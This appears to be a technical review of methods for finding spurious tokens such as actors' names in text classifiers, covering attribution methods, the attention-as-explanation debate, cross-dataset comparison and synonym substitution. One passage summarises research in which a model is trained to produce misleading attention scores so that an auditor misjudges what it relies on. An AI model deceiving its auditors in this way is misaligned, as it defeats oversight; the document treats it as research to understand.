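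Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), scores words by what those heads take from them. GPT-2 classifies a review by choosing between "A" for negative and "B" for positive at the last position of the prompt. For any list of numbers z inside the network, let D(z) be the amount that z adds to the raw score of "A" minus the amount it adds to that of "B". HTA first selects the heads whose output has a D above a chosen threshold, ignoring the sign. The score of the token at position i is then

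HTA(i) = Σₕ aₕ(i) × D(xₕ(i)Wₕ),

where the sum runs over the selected heads. Here aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to position i from the last position, xₕ(i) is the list of numbers at position i when it enters the head's layer, and Wₕ is the head's learned table for converting that list into its output.

The second factor, D, can separate tokens that plain attention would rank equally. Suppose a head gives an actor's name and a comma attention scores of 0.4 each. If D is 3 for the name and 0.1 for the comma, their HTA scores are 1.2 and 0.04.

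To compare methods, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the planted "negative" actor or a neutral name into each. A good method should give the planted name a clearly larger score, whether positive or negative. HTA and LIME separated the two sets of scores about equally well by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted name outscores a randomly chosen neutral one. Both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets, so a user guessing a cut-off would make fewer mistakes with it. HTA needs one run of the model per review, while LIME needs at least a thousand.

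This test measures whether a method can distinguish one name from another, not whether it ranks the planted token first in its text, so a method could pass and still rank both names below "the". The test also favors HTA, because its designers built it after studying how GPT-2 processes these names. They didn't test Grad-L2, the best method for BERT, or plain attention scores.

Switching off the selected heads gives more direct evidence that they matter. In the model tested, a contradictory name then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. Most of the remaining loss was on negative reviews with the "positive" actor, where accuracy was still 11 points below normal. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for the missing ones, so the repair may not hold in more complicated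 cases.

On reviews without planted names, HTA gave the highest score in one review to the last piece of "Tarantino", which could be a cue that GPT-2 had learned on its own. In another it highlighted the "10" of "4/10", because GPT-2 reads from left to right and the rating is complete only at the "10". This is useful for ratings, but HTA's developers acknowledge a related weakness. If the model gathers a sentence's information at its full stop, HTA will give the full stop a high score, though the information came from the words before it. The problem could be worse in BERT, where every position takes in information from both sides. HTA's developers tested it only on actors' names and on GPT-2, a 2019 model far smaller than current language models. The best method for BERT was among the worst for an LSTM, so these rankings may not hold for newer models.

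### The dispute over attention

In 2019, two years before Wang and colleagues chose attention scores for their method, researchers were debating whether these scores can explain predictions. Jain and Wallace started the debate with *Attention is not Explanation*, which made two arguments based on experiments with recurrent networks such as the LSTM. First, attention scores agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, although those two measures agreed well with each other. Second, they could shuffle a trained model's attention scores, or search for very different ones, and still get nearly the same prediction. They argued that if many sets of scores lead to the same output, the original set can't be trusted as the reason for it.

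In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result and disputed the second. The parts of a model that compute attention scores are trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the scores by hand, separately for every text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. The average IMDB review had 179 tokens, all feeding into a single output number, so it was no surprise that other weightings could give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might be one explanation without being the only one.

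They backed this up with their own tests. In one, they forced an LSTM to give every position equal attention. On news articles this hardly lowered its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, so attention contributed little there. On hospital records used to predict diabetes, F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71. In another test, they gave the LSTM's attention scores to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On IMDB this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the LSTM's scores, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights. It reached only 0.700 with scores from a model they had trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. The original scores therefore contained information about which words mattered that the substitute scores lacked. On anemia records, however, the substitute scores worked just as well.

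*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), by Pruthi and colleagues, changed the training procedure so that the model itself produced misleading attention scores. This avoided the objection about replacing scores by hand. An auditor could inspect the finished model's real scores and still get a false idea of what it relied on.

Serrano and Smith set the highest attention scores in trained models to zero and found that they often had to remove a great many before the prediction changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith got a better ranking of words by combining each attention score with its gradient.

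These results matter to different users of attention:

- Someone who shows a customer the attention scores for one decision, as the reason for that decision, has to answer Jain and Wallace's second argument. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply allows them to offer the scores as a partial account.
- An outside auditor has to worry about Pruthi and colleagues' result, because a developer could have trained the model to hide its reliance on, say, names. The worry is smaller for developers who trained their own classifier in the ordinary way.
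- Wang and colleagues use attention to rank words across a dataset. For them the important findings are Jain and Wallace's first one, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted, and Serrano and Smith's.

If attention ranks words differently from gradients and deletion, a shortlist based on attention will probably omit some important words and include some unimportant ones. The simpler network's success suggests that the shortlist would still be much better than a random one. But an LSTM of this kind has one attention layer on top, while standard BERT has twelve, so we can only guess how large the error would be in BERT.

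*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worried about attention when they already had methods designed to measure importance. Wang and colleagues prefer attention because it is fast. Speed is a weaker reason to choose it over Grad-L2, which needs only one gradient computation per text and did almost perfectly on BERT.

Papers still disagree about whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a useful partial explanation, and checks it by removing the highest-scoring sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) did not involve planted cues, but it studied attention in a language model told not to use a certain word. The share of attention on the forbidden word was almost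 the same when the model used it anyway (0.011) as when it complied (0.012). The paper cautions that attention shows where information could flow but does not directly show what the model uses.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer usually doesn't, and may be inspecting a model that has no spurious cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both situations in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using only images. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For comparison, they also trained models without planted cues and confirmed that adding a cue to an image hardly ever changed these models' predictions.

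Four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, produced heat maps of the important pixels. The experimenters scored how similar the heat maps were, with scores above 0.75 meaning high visual similarity and scores from 0.2 to 0.4 meaning weak similarity. When a model relied on the tag and the tag was in the picture, a perfect heat map would highlight only the tag. Compared with that ideal, the maps from integrated gradients scored 0.67 for hands, 0.47 for knees and 0.79 for dogs.

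Integrated gradients gave false positives on the clean models. When the pictures included the tag, these models' maps had similarities of 0.46, 0.41 and 0.77 to the same tag-only ideal, though the tag had almost no influence on their predictions. For dogs, the similarity barely differed between a model that depended on the tag and one that ignored it. Someone who concluded from a highlighted tag that the model was using it would often have been wrong.

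If the user had only pictures without the cue, the heat maps did not clearly show a problem either. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw heat maps and others saw different kinds of explanation. No group reliably rejected the faulty model without being told about a possible cue. Once told, only the group using TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, reliably rejected it. Even then, people with heat maps gave the faulty model a middling rating.

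In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contained more information than people could see in them. They too worked with images, using computer-generated shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which sort of model it came from, and tested it on explanations from new models. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it did as well with pictures that had no cue and came from classes unrelated to the cue, where a person would see nothing wrong.

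Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scale in their reply. In a toy example, they compared heat maps of pure noise with the ideal map and got a similarity of 0.965, where perfect maps get 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had reported near-zero similarity between random images, so the scale evidently behaves differently on different pictures. This makes Adebayo and colleagues' exact figures less reliable, though it doesn't account for the results of the user study.

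Cardozo and colleagues' result is of limited practical help because their detector learned from many models with exactly the cue it was supposed to detect. A developer with a single classifier and an unknown cue has no such collection, and making one would require knowing the cue. They show that the information exists, but not how to extract it for a new cue.

Spurious cues are easier to notice in text than in images, because a ranked vocabulary shows the word "Spielberg" itself, while a blurred background is hard to spot in a heat map. The reader still has to realise that the word is suspicious. False alarms are harder to rule out. Bastings and colleagues report rankings only for models that had learned the cue, so their near-perfect figures for Grad-L2 don't show how it ranks the same tokens in a clean model. An unusual token might get a high score just because it is unusual. The neutral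 names in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment are a partial check, since they scored lower than the planted ones in the same model.

In a three-step method, a false alarm at the first step does less harm than a miss. If the first step lists "Cuisinart" although the classifier ignores it, swapping it for another brand should leave the output unchanged, so the synonym-substitution test can remove it. No later step can recover a real cue that the first step missed.

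### What a score cannot guarantee

The experiments do not show whether a better-designed method could avoid these failures. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large class of methods, including integrated gradients, can offer no general guarantee. Their theorems cover methods that have the completeness property and are linear. Linear here means that if a model is the sum of one function per feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

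A user can't tell from the attribution score whether the output would change if one feature moved a little from its present value, though that is a natural way to ask whether a model relies on a spurious feature. For example, if a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. The table shows four possible models, all with an output of 0 at the baseline.

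| How the output changes from 0 to 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 0.4 by the halfway point, then stays there | 0.4 | none |
| Stays at 0 until 0.8, then rises to 0.4 and keeps rising | 0.4 | output rises |
| Rises to 0.9 by the halfway point, then falls to 0.4 and keeps falling | 0.4 | output falls |
| Rises to 0.5 by the halfway point, then falls to 0 and keeps falling | 0 | output falls |

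A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Suppose a user decides from the score alone whether the model is sensitive to the feature, and answers "yes" with probability p when the score is 0.4. The user is then right about the second model with probability p and about the first with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a weighted coin. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many features, because adding functions of the other features doesn't change this feature's score.

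The theorems need two main assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the small range of values the user is asking about, as a blank input normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions with bends like those in the table, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. The theorems don't apply to simple linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

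"No better than guessing" refers to the worst case over all such models. Integrated gradients can do better on the models that training actually produces, and with a suitable baseline it found nearly all the single planted tokens in IMDB reviews. The theorems show that completeness doesn't guarantee this success. A guarantee would require additional assumptions about the training data or how the model learned. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, the same methods often failed to reveal how a model would respond to a change.

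The theorems don't cover Grad-L2 or attention scores, which are not complete, but that isn't a reason to prefer either. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and replacing one name with another changes the embedding a lot. The theorems apply to continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. A developer can test whether a classifier relies on "Spielberg" by replacing the name in every review that contains it and recording how the outputs change. Each replacement takes one extra run per review, so attribution scores can still help the developer choose which words to try first.

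## Does comparing datasets separate genuine words from domain-specific ones?

The cross-dataset comparison of Wang and colleagues can remove words like "good", but on its own it can't distinguish "Spielberg" from genuine but domain-specific words such as "ambitious" or "delicious". All of these can score low in the second dataset just because they are rare there.

### One classifier, two datasets

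The program trains a classifier on dataset A, then runs that same classifier on A and on B. This gives each word w a final importance score s(w) in each dataset, computed with the averaging, logarithm and rarity penalty of the extraction step. The two sets of scores may cover different ranges, so the program rescales each to run from 0 to 1:

r(w) = (s(w) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

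It then subtracts one rescaled score from the other,

d(w) = r_A(w) − r_B(w),

and ranks the words again by d. The words at the top matter in A but not in B, and the program treats them as possible spurious tokens of A.

In their main sentiment experiment, Wang and colleagues train a classifier on SST-2 film reviews and run it on both SST-2 and Yelp. They mention no classifier trained on Yelp, so the Yelp list appears to show what a film-review classifier relies on when applied to restaurant reviews. A classifier trained on Yelp might rely on other words. For Amazon products, they train a classifier on reviews of kitchen goods and run it on those and on electronics reviews.

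Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, object that several datasets for one task can be expensive to collect. Using one classifier reduces this expense because the extraction formulas use the classifier's predicted labels rather than the correct ones, so in principle the second dataset, B, could be unlabelled text.

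The disadvantage is that attention scores have to work on texts unlike those the classifier was trained on. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested this with a BERT classifier trained on SST film reviews. They hid the tokens that each method scored highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the tokens with the highest attention scores gave 0.22 on film reviews and 0.28 on Yelp, while hiding random tokens gave 0.19 and 0.21. Attention was therefore no worse on Yelp than on film reviews, but it was only a little better than random selection on either dataset. Hiding the tokens that scored highest when attention was multiplied by its gradient gave 0.39 and 0.48.

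Attention did worse on some Amazon reviews. With a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments, it did no better than random choice on other instrument reviews (0.26 for both) and worse than random on grocery reviews (0.22 against 0.27). Averaging attention scores over thousands of reviews may still produce a useful ranking, but this classifier's scores contain little signal.

### The comparison, worked through

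The example below uses invented numbers. The film and restaurant datasets have 5,000 reviews each, and λ is 8. In each dataset, the average scores add up to 10 and the final scores range from −19 to −5. Each word has the same average score in both datasets, so that the effect of word frequency is visible.

| Word | Average score | Count in films | Count in restaurants | Rescaled, films | Rescaled, restaurants | Difference |
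|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.12 | 400 | 900 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Spielberg | 0.15 | 20 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| ambitious | 0.13 | 25 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| delicious | 0.14 | 2 | 300 | 0.53 | 0.95 | −0.42 |

The final score for "Spielberg" in the film reviews is −6.83, as in the extraction example, which rescales to (−6.83 + 19) / 14 = 0.87. In the restaurant reviews, the logarithm of the word's share is still −4.20, but the penalty is 7.28 because the word appears twice. Its final score is therefore −4.20 − 7.28 = −11.48, which rescales to 0.54.

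"Good" has a difference close to zero, so the program drops it. The genuine word "ambitious" ranks just ahead of "Spielberg".

"Delicious" has a large difference in the opposite direction, but this isn't evidence that it is spurious here, because a classifier trained on film reviews can't have learned a shortcut from the labels of restaurant reviews it never saw. A developer looking for spurious tokens in restaurant reviews would train on those reviews and subtract the other way. If the scores stayed the same, "delicious" would then get 0.42 and top the list, as "Spielberg" does for films. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "ambitious" and "delicious" still rank high after the comparison.

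### How rarity affects the difference

Every large difference in the table comes from the rarity penalty. Setting λ to 0 would give all four words a difference of zero if the two ranges still matched.

Real averages will differ between datasets, but we have reason to expect similar ones for a spurious token. If the classifier has learned to associate "Spielberg" with "positive", it carries that association into restaurant reviews, so a review that mentions his visit to a pizzeria could get the same undeserved push towards "positive" as a film review. Running the same classifier on B doesn't show whether the association holds there.

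More data can therefore make a spurious word harder to find. Suppose the restaurant dataset had 50,000 reviews instead of 5,000, and Spielberg's name appeared at the same rate. The name would then occur 20 times, as it does in the film reviews, so the penalty would be the same in both datasets. If nothing else changed, the difference would fall from 0.33 to zero, and the program would discard the name as probably genuine.

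The score contains one signal that isn't about frequency, because its sign follows the prediction for the whole sentence. Suppose a word occurs 100 times in each dataset and its signed score is always 0.18 or −0.18. If the classifier predicts positive for 90% of the word's film sentences but only 55% of its restaurant sentences, its average score is 0.144 for films and 0.018 for restaurants. That eightfold fall lowers the logarithm by 2.08 and produces a difference of 0.15 on the scale used above.

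This is less than half the difference that rarity alone produces for "Spielberg". The two effects would be equal at a λ of about 3.6, so the user's choice of λ determines which is larger. The signal is also weakest for the most harmful words. If a classifier relies on a name so heavily that it predicts "positive" wherever the name appears, the name's scores have the same sign in both datasets and don't cancel.

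Rescaling adds another problem, because every word's rescaled score depends on the lowest and highest scores in the dataset. If the lowest score in the restaurant reviews were −25 instead of −19, the rescaled score of "Spielberg" there would be 0.68 instead of 0.54. The difference between its rescaled scores in the two datasets would shrink from 0.33 to 0.19, even though its original scores had not changed. The lowest scores usually belong to words seen once, which makes them a poor basis for a scale. Comparing the words' ranks in the two datasets would avoid this dependence on extreme values, but frequency would still have an effect.

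The program also needs a rule for words that never occur in B. If it gives them a score of 0 there, it flags every important word missing from B as possibly spurious. If it skips them, it can't flag a director's name that never appears in the restaurant reviews.

### Words that B lacks and cues that B shares

The comparison can leave a genuine word on the list of suspected spurious words if the word is rare in B, as "ambitious" is. It can also remove a spurious word from the list if that word matters in both datasets.

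Ravuru and Srivastava take the objection about shared cues further, arguing that when a spurious pattern comes from the way people annotated the data, the reference dataset usually contains it too. For example, the researchers who built MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, paid workers to write sentences that contradicted given ones, and many workers used words like "never". Workers on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, received similar instructions. If a classifier trained on MNLI treated "never" as a sign of contradiction, the word would look important in both datasets, and the comparison would not flag it as spurious.

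Changing the second dataset reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reviews of kitchen goods and electronics share a website, a format and probably many reviewers, so they have much of their vocabulary in common, and comparing them will wrongly flag fewer genuine words. But any habit of Amazon reviewers that the classifier uses as a shortcut will probably appear in both datasets and be missed. Film and restaurant reviews share fewer habits, but many more genuine words appear in only one of them.

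In *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) used separate conditions for frequency and importance to find words that prevent a hate-speech classifier from working on text from a new source. A word had to be among the best signs that a text came from the training dataset, according to a simple word-counting classifier trained to tell the training and new datasets apart. It also had to rank high, by attribution score, for the hate-speech labels. In one of their datasets, which contains many sexist tweets about women in sport, the method picked out "football", "commentary" and "competition", but also "sexist", which seems more relevant to the label.

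They then penalised the classifier during training for relying on these words. This raised the average macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights both labels equally, from 58.1 to 60.5 over six transfers between three datasets. Choosing the words by a statistical test on frequency alone gave an average of 57.9, so the attribution scores provided useful information that word counts did not.

However, the gain doesn't show that the words were spurious, because penalising a genuine word does little harm on a new dataset where the word hardly occurs. Whether a word is spurious or genuine but domain-specific may not matter to someone who only wants the classifier to work on the new dataset, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which words the classifier shouldn't rely on.

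### Comparing labels instead of importance scores

Other researchers also use stability across datasets to choose features, but they require something else to be stable. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) states the usual assumption. There is some set of features S for which

p_e(y | x_S) = p_f(y | x_S)

for every pair of environments e and f. Here y is the correct label and x_S are the values of the features in S. In words, once you know these features, the chance of each label is the same everywhere. The features themselves may be common in one environment and rare in another.

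Under this condition, the rarity of "delicious" in film reviews doesn't make it suspect. Suppose 285 of the 300 restaurant reviews that contain the word are positive, as are both of the film reviews that contain it. The rates, 95% and 100%, are consistent. For "Spielberg", suppose 16 of 20 film reviews are positive and 1 of 2 restaurant reviews. Two reviews are too few to show whether the rate differs, so the comparison is inconclusive. Comparing importance would have flagged both words, "delicious" in the restaurant reviews and "Spielberg" in the film reviews.

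In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a small calculation to show how a change in the mix of texts can expose a spurious cue. The task is to predict whether a beer reviewer rated the smell highly. The review contains a passage about the smell, an overall verdict and a passage about the taste, each either favourable or unfavourable. Only the smell passage determines the rating. The overall verdict follows from the rating, and the taste passage merely tends to agree with the other two.

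In the first environment, half the smell passages are favourable, and each of the three passages predicts the rating correctly 90% of the time, so predictive power alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. In the second environment, 60% of the smell passages are favourable and nothing else about the process changes. The smell passage still predicts the rating correctly 90% of the time, but a favourable overall verdict now goes with a high rating 92.6% of the time, and an unfavourable one with a low rating 86.7% of the time. For the taste passage, the figures are 91.2% and 88.3%.

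The calculation uses exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Reliably detecting a change from 90% to 92.6% would take well over a thousand reviews with the cue in each environment. A director's name will rarely occur that often, so a small change in the mix won't be enough to show that the name is spurious.

To apply the idea to real text, Chang and colleagues train three networks together. The first selects part of each text, the second predicts the label from that selection, and the third predicts the label from both the selection and the environment the text came from. If adding the environment improves the prediction, the selected words must relate differently to the label in different environments, so training pushes the first network to select other words.

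They tested this on film reviews by adding a comma or a full stop to the start of each one. The mark agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% in the test data. A system that selected whichever words best predicted the label chose the added punctuation in 78% of test reviews and had a test accuracy of 72%. The new system never chose it and had a test accuracy of 87%.

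The importance comparison would probably miss this cue. Every text in both halves contains the punctuation, and a single classifier would rely on it about equally in both, so the difference in importance would be close to zero. Chang and colleagues can detect it because they compare how often the mark agrees with the correct label. But their method needs correct labels for every environment, and it trains a new system instead of examining an existing one.

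The results on real beer reviews were more mixed. When each system selected 20 words about a beer's appearance, 58% of the new system's words matched the passages that people had marked, compared with 14% and 16% for two rivals. When each selected 10 words about aroma, one rival did slightly better than the new system. *Invariant Rationalization* created its environments by sorting the reviews by how closely the ratings for different qualities correlated, which ensured that the spurious relation varied in strength.

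Such variation is essential. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) gives an example in which bad grammar goes with toxic comments on Reddit but not in the *New York Times* comments section. A predictor that has to work equally well in both places can't rely on grammar. If bad grammar went with toxicity to the same degree in both, the predictor could keep using it. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021), which applies the three-network method to toxic comments, also assumes that the predictive power of spurious features varies. The objection about shared cues therefore applies to this whole family of methods.

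One way around this is to create the variation artificially. In the paper on controlled generation, the user supplies a transformation that destroys the real relation between text and label but keeps a spurious one. Any predictor that can still guess the label from the transformed text must be using the spurious relation, and its guesses can help sort the original texts into new environments where that relation varies in strength. The user doesn't need to list the spurious cues, but must know enough about the task to design the transformation.

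### More datasets, or a matched vocabulary

A third dataset can help with some domain-specific words. Suppose the invented classifier also classifies hotel reviews, where "good" gets a rescaled score of 0.95, "delicious" 0.90 and "Spielberg" 0.54. "Delicious" is then important in two of the three datasets and "Spielberg" in only one, so a program could keep as suspects only the words that are important in a single dataset. "Ambitious" would remain a suspect until someone added a dataset where it is used, such as book reviews. The program would still miss a spurious cue that all the datasets share.

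*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written text, compares the importance of features across 14 combinations of domains and text generators. The features are general properties of a text, such as its length or the variety of its words. The study defines a feature's stability as its mean importance across the combinations divided by the standard deviation. Burstiness had the third-highest importance when all the data were pooled, but comparing the combinations showed that it was less stable than entropy or lexical diversity.

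The same formula works less well for words. With the three rescaled scores above, "good" gets a stability of about 200, but "delicious" and "Spielberg" both get about 4.2. The standard deviation doesn't distinguish a word that is important in every dataset but one from a word that is important in only one. The formula is better suited to properties like length, which every text has, than to words that many texts lack.

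A feature that helps in every domain can still help much more in some than in others. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors on ten domains they hadn't seen in training. Removing the lexical richness features lowered performance on all ten, by 2.0 to 27.8 percentage points. A rule that rejects features as spurious when their importance varies widely could have excluded the most dependable group of features in the experiment.

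*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extracts features from inside a language model and, instead of comparing importance, measures how well each feature alone separates human-written from AI-written text in each domain. Features that do well in many domains count as "general" and the others as domain-specific. The paper doesn't infer that a domain-specific feature is spurious, and the same caution would apply to a list of domain-specific words.

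Another possible fix is to match the vocabulary. A program could compare only words that occur at least 50 times in both datasets, or take samples in which each word occurs equally often. Rarity would then have little effect on the difference. But the program would also exclude "Spielberg" and most other names, because few restaurant reviews mention them. A developer could collect other texts that mention Spielberg, but only after suspecting the name, and the method was supposed to make that unnecessary.

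### Attribution drift between whole domains

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tried to turn differences in attribution into a warning. They reasoned that if a classifier relies on different words in a new domain, it will probably make more mistakes there. Their Attribution Drift Score for a source domain S and a target domain T is

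ADS(S, T) = 1 − cos(IG_S, IG_T),

where IG_S and IG_T are lists of the average integrated-gradients score of each token in the two domains. The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional to each other and 0 when they have no important words in common.

Suppose "good", "Spielberg" and "delicious" have average scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 in film reviews, and 0.4, 0 and 0.3 in restaurant reviews. The cosine between the two sets of scores is 0.16 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64, so the drift score is 0.36. If "ambitious" replaced "Spielberg" with the same scores, the drift score would still be 0.36, even though the classifier would be relying only on genuine words.

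Harkare and colleagues used film reviews, Amazon reviews, hotel reviews and tweets, which make 12 pairs of source and target. For each pair they compared the drift score with the generalization gap, the difference between the classifier's F1 on the source and on the target. They tried three versions:

| Version | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| A separate classifier for each domain | 0.21 |
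| The source classifier on both domains | 0.007 |
| The source classifier, counting only tokens found in both domains | 0.04 |

None of these is a useful prediction. Harkare and colleagues explain the last result by saying that the tokens two domains share are mostly general sentiment words like "great" and "terrible", whose scores are stable. Restricting the comparison to shared tokens therefore removes the domain-specific ones that the drift score was meant to capture. In the invented example, only "good" would remain, and the drift score would be zero.

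For the version that runs the source classifier on both domains without this restriction, they say the drift scores, which were high for every pair (0.72 to 0.96), varied too little to produce a correlation. This is only a partial explanation, because a correlation doesn't depend on the width of the range. Small real differences can still produce a strong correlation unless noise in the scores hides them.

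The version with separate classifiers is also limited by its formula, which gives the same score whichever domain is the source. It therefore can't predict differences in the performance gap between the two directions, and the gap depends strongly on direction. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fell from an F1 of 0.93 to 0.62 on tweets after training on film reviews, while one trained on tweets fell only from 0.86 to 0.82 on film reviews.

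Twelve pairs is also a very small sample. Even if the pairs were independent, a measured correlation of 0.21 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7. Since the pairs reuse the same four domains, the real uncertainty is probably greater. The experiment doesn't support the drift score, but it can't rule out a moderate correlation.

The experiment also tests a different claim from the one Wang and colleagues make. A drift score combines thousands of words into one number, which is used to predict how badly a classifier will do in a new domain. That prediction could fail because tweets are short and informal, regardless of how individual words differ between domains. A list that put "Spielberg" near the top would be useful even if no summary of it could predict the drop in performance. The experiment had no labels for individual words, so it can't show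 how many words a cross-dataset comparison sorts correctly. The explanation for the shared-vocabulary version still applies, though, because a comparison limited to words that both domains use will leave out most of the names it is meant to find.

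## What does it show when a synonym changes the prediction?

The cross-dataset comparison leaves both "Spielberg" and "ambitious" on the list of suspects, and the synonym-substitution test is meant to separate them.

### Running the test

For each suspect, Wang and colleagues collect up to N replacements from three sources. One is a set of word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning. The program takes words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the suspect's. The other two sources are WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, and DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia.

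The program finds every sentence that contains the suspect word and makes one new version for each replacement. It then compares the classifier's accuracy on the original and new sentences. If the difference is smaller than a cut-off δ, the program treats the word as probably genuine and drops it from the list.

Suppose "Spielberg" and "ambitious" each occur in 40 sentences, and the program has five replacements for each word, which makes 200 new sentences per word. For both words, the classifier is right on 36 of the 40 original sentences (90%). It is right on 150 of the new "Spielberg" sentences (75%) and 176 of the new "ambitious" sentences (88%). With δ set at 5 percentage points, "Spielberg" stays on the list because accuracy fell by 15 points, and "ambitious" comes off because accuracy fell by only 2.

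Wang and colleagues give two examples from Amazon reviews. A customer complains that a container let bread go stale, and the classifier correctly labels the review negative. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" changes the label to positive. Another customer likes a replacement remote control and mentions a remote-control app on an iPhone. Changing "iPhone" to "ipod" turns the prediction from positive to negative.

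### How counter-fitting finds synonyms

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because programs learn them from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in nearly the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that "cheaper" and "inexpensive" are among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. Substituting such neighbours would often reverse the meaning of a review.

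Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It searches for new vectors that make the sum of three costs as small as possible. With the distance between two words defined as 1 − cosine, and with the settings that Mrkšić and colleagues used, the costs are:

- **Antonyms:** max(0, cosine) for each pair. The cost disappears when the two vectors are at right angles or further apart.
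- **Synonyms:** 1 − cosine for each pair. The cost disappears when the vectors point in the same direction.
- **Original neighbours:** max(0, new distance − old distance) for each pair of words that started close together. This keeps most of what the vectors had captured from real text.

If "expensive" has a cosine of 0.7 with both "inexpensive" and "costly", the antonym pair gets a penalty of 0.7 and the synonym pair a penalty of 0.3. The adjustment therefore pushes "inexpensive" away from "expensive" and pulls "costly" closer. The third penalty moves nearby words along with them, so some pairs improve even though they are on neither the synonym list nor the antonym list.

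Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The rank correlation between the GloVe vectors and human similarity ratings on a standard set of word pairs rose from 0.41 to 0.58. The neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

"Afford" is related to "expensive" but can't replace it in a sentence. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points out that the synonym and antonym loss terms move each pair regardless of its relation to other words. Each word also has only one vector, however many senses it has, so the method can't select the sense a sentence requires.

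### The argument from a changed prediction

The inference from a changed prediction to a spurious word runs as follows:

1. The replacement keeps the meaning of the sentence.
2. If the meaning stays the same, so does the correct label.
3. A classifier that relies on meaning will therefore keep its prediction.
4. If the prediction changes, the classifier relies on the form of the original word, so the word is spurious.

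In sentiment classification, replacing a word with a synonym usually leaves the correct label unchanged, but this isn't true of every task. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives the example of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The same problem arises in any task where the label depends on wording, such as identifying a text's author.

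A replacement can also change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label. An iPod is a different product from an iPhone, but the customer's opinion of the remote control doesn't depend on which one runs the app. The changed prediction is therefore good evidence that the classifier was using something irrelevant, even though the two words aren't synonyms. The argument only requires that the replacement keep the correct label.

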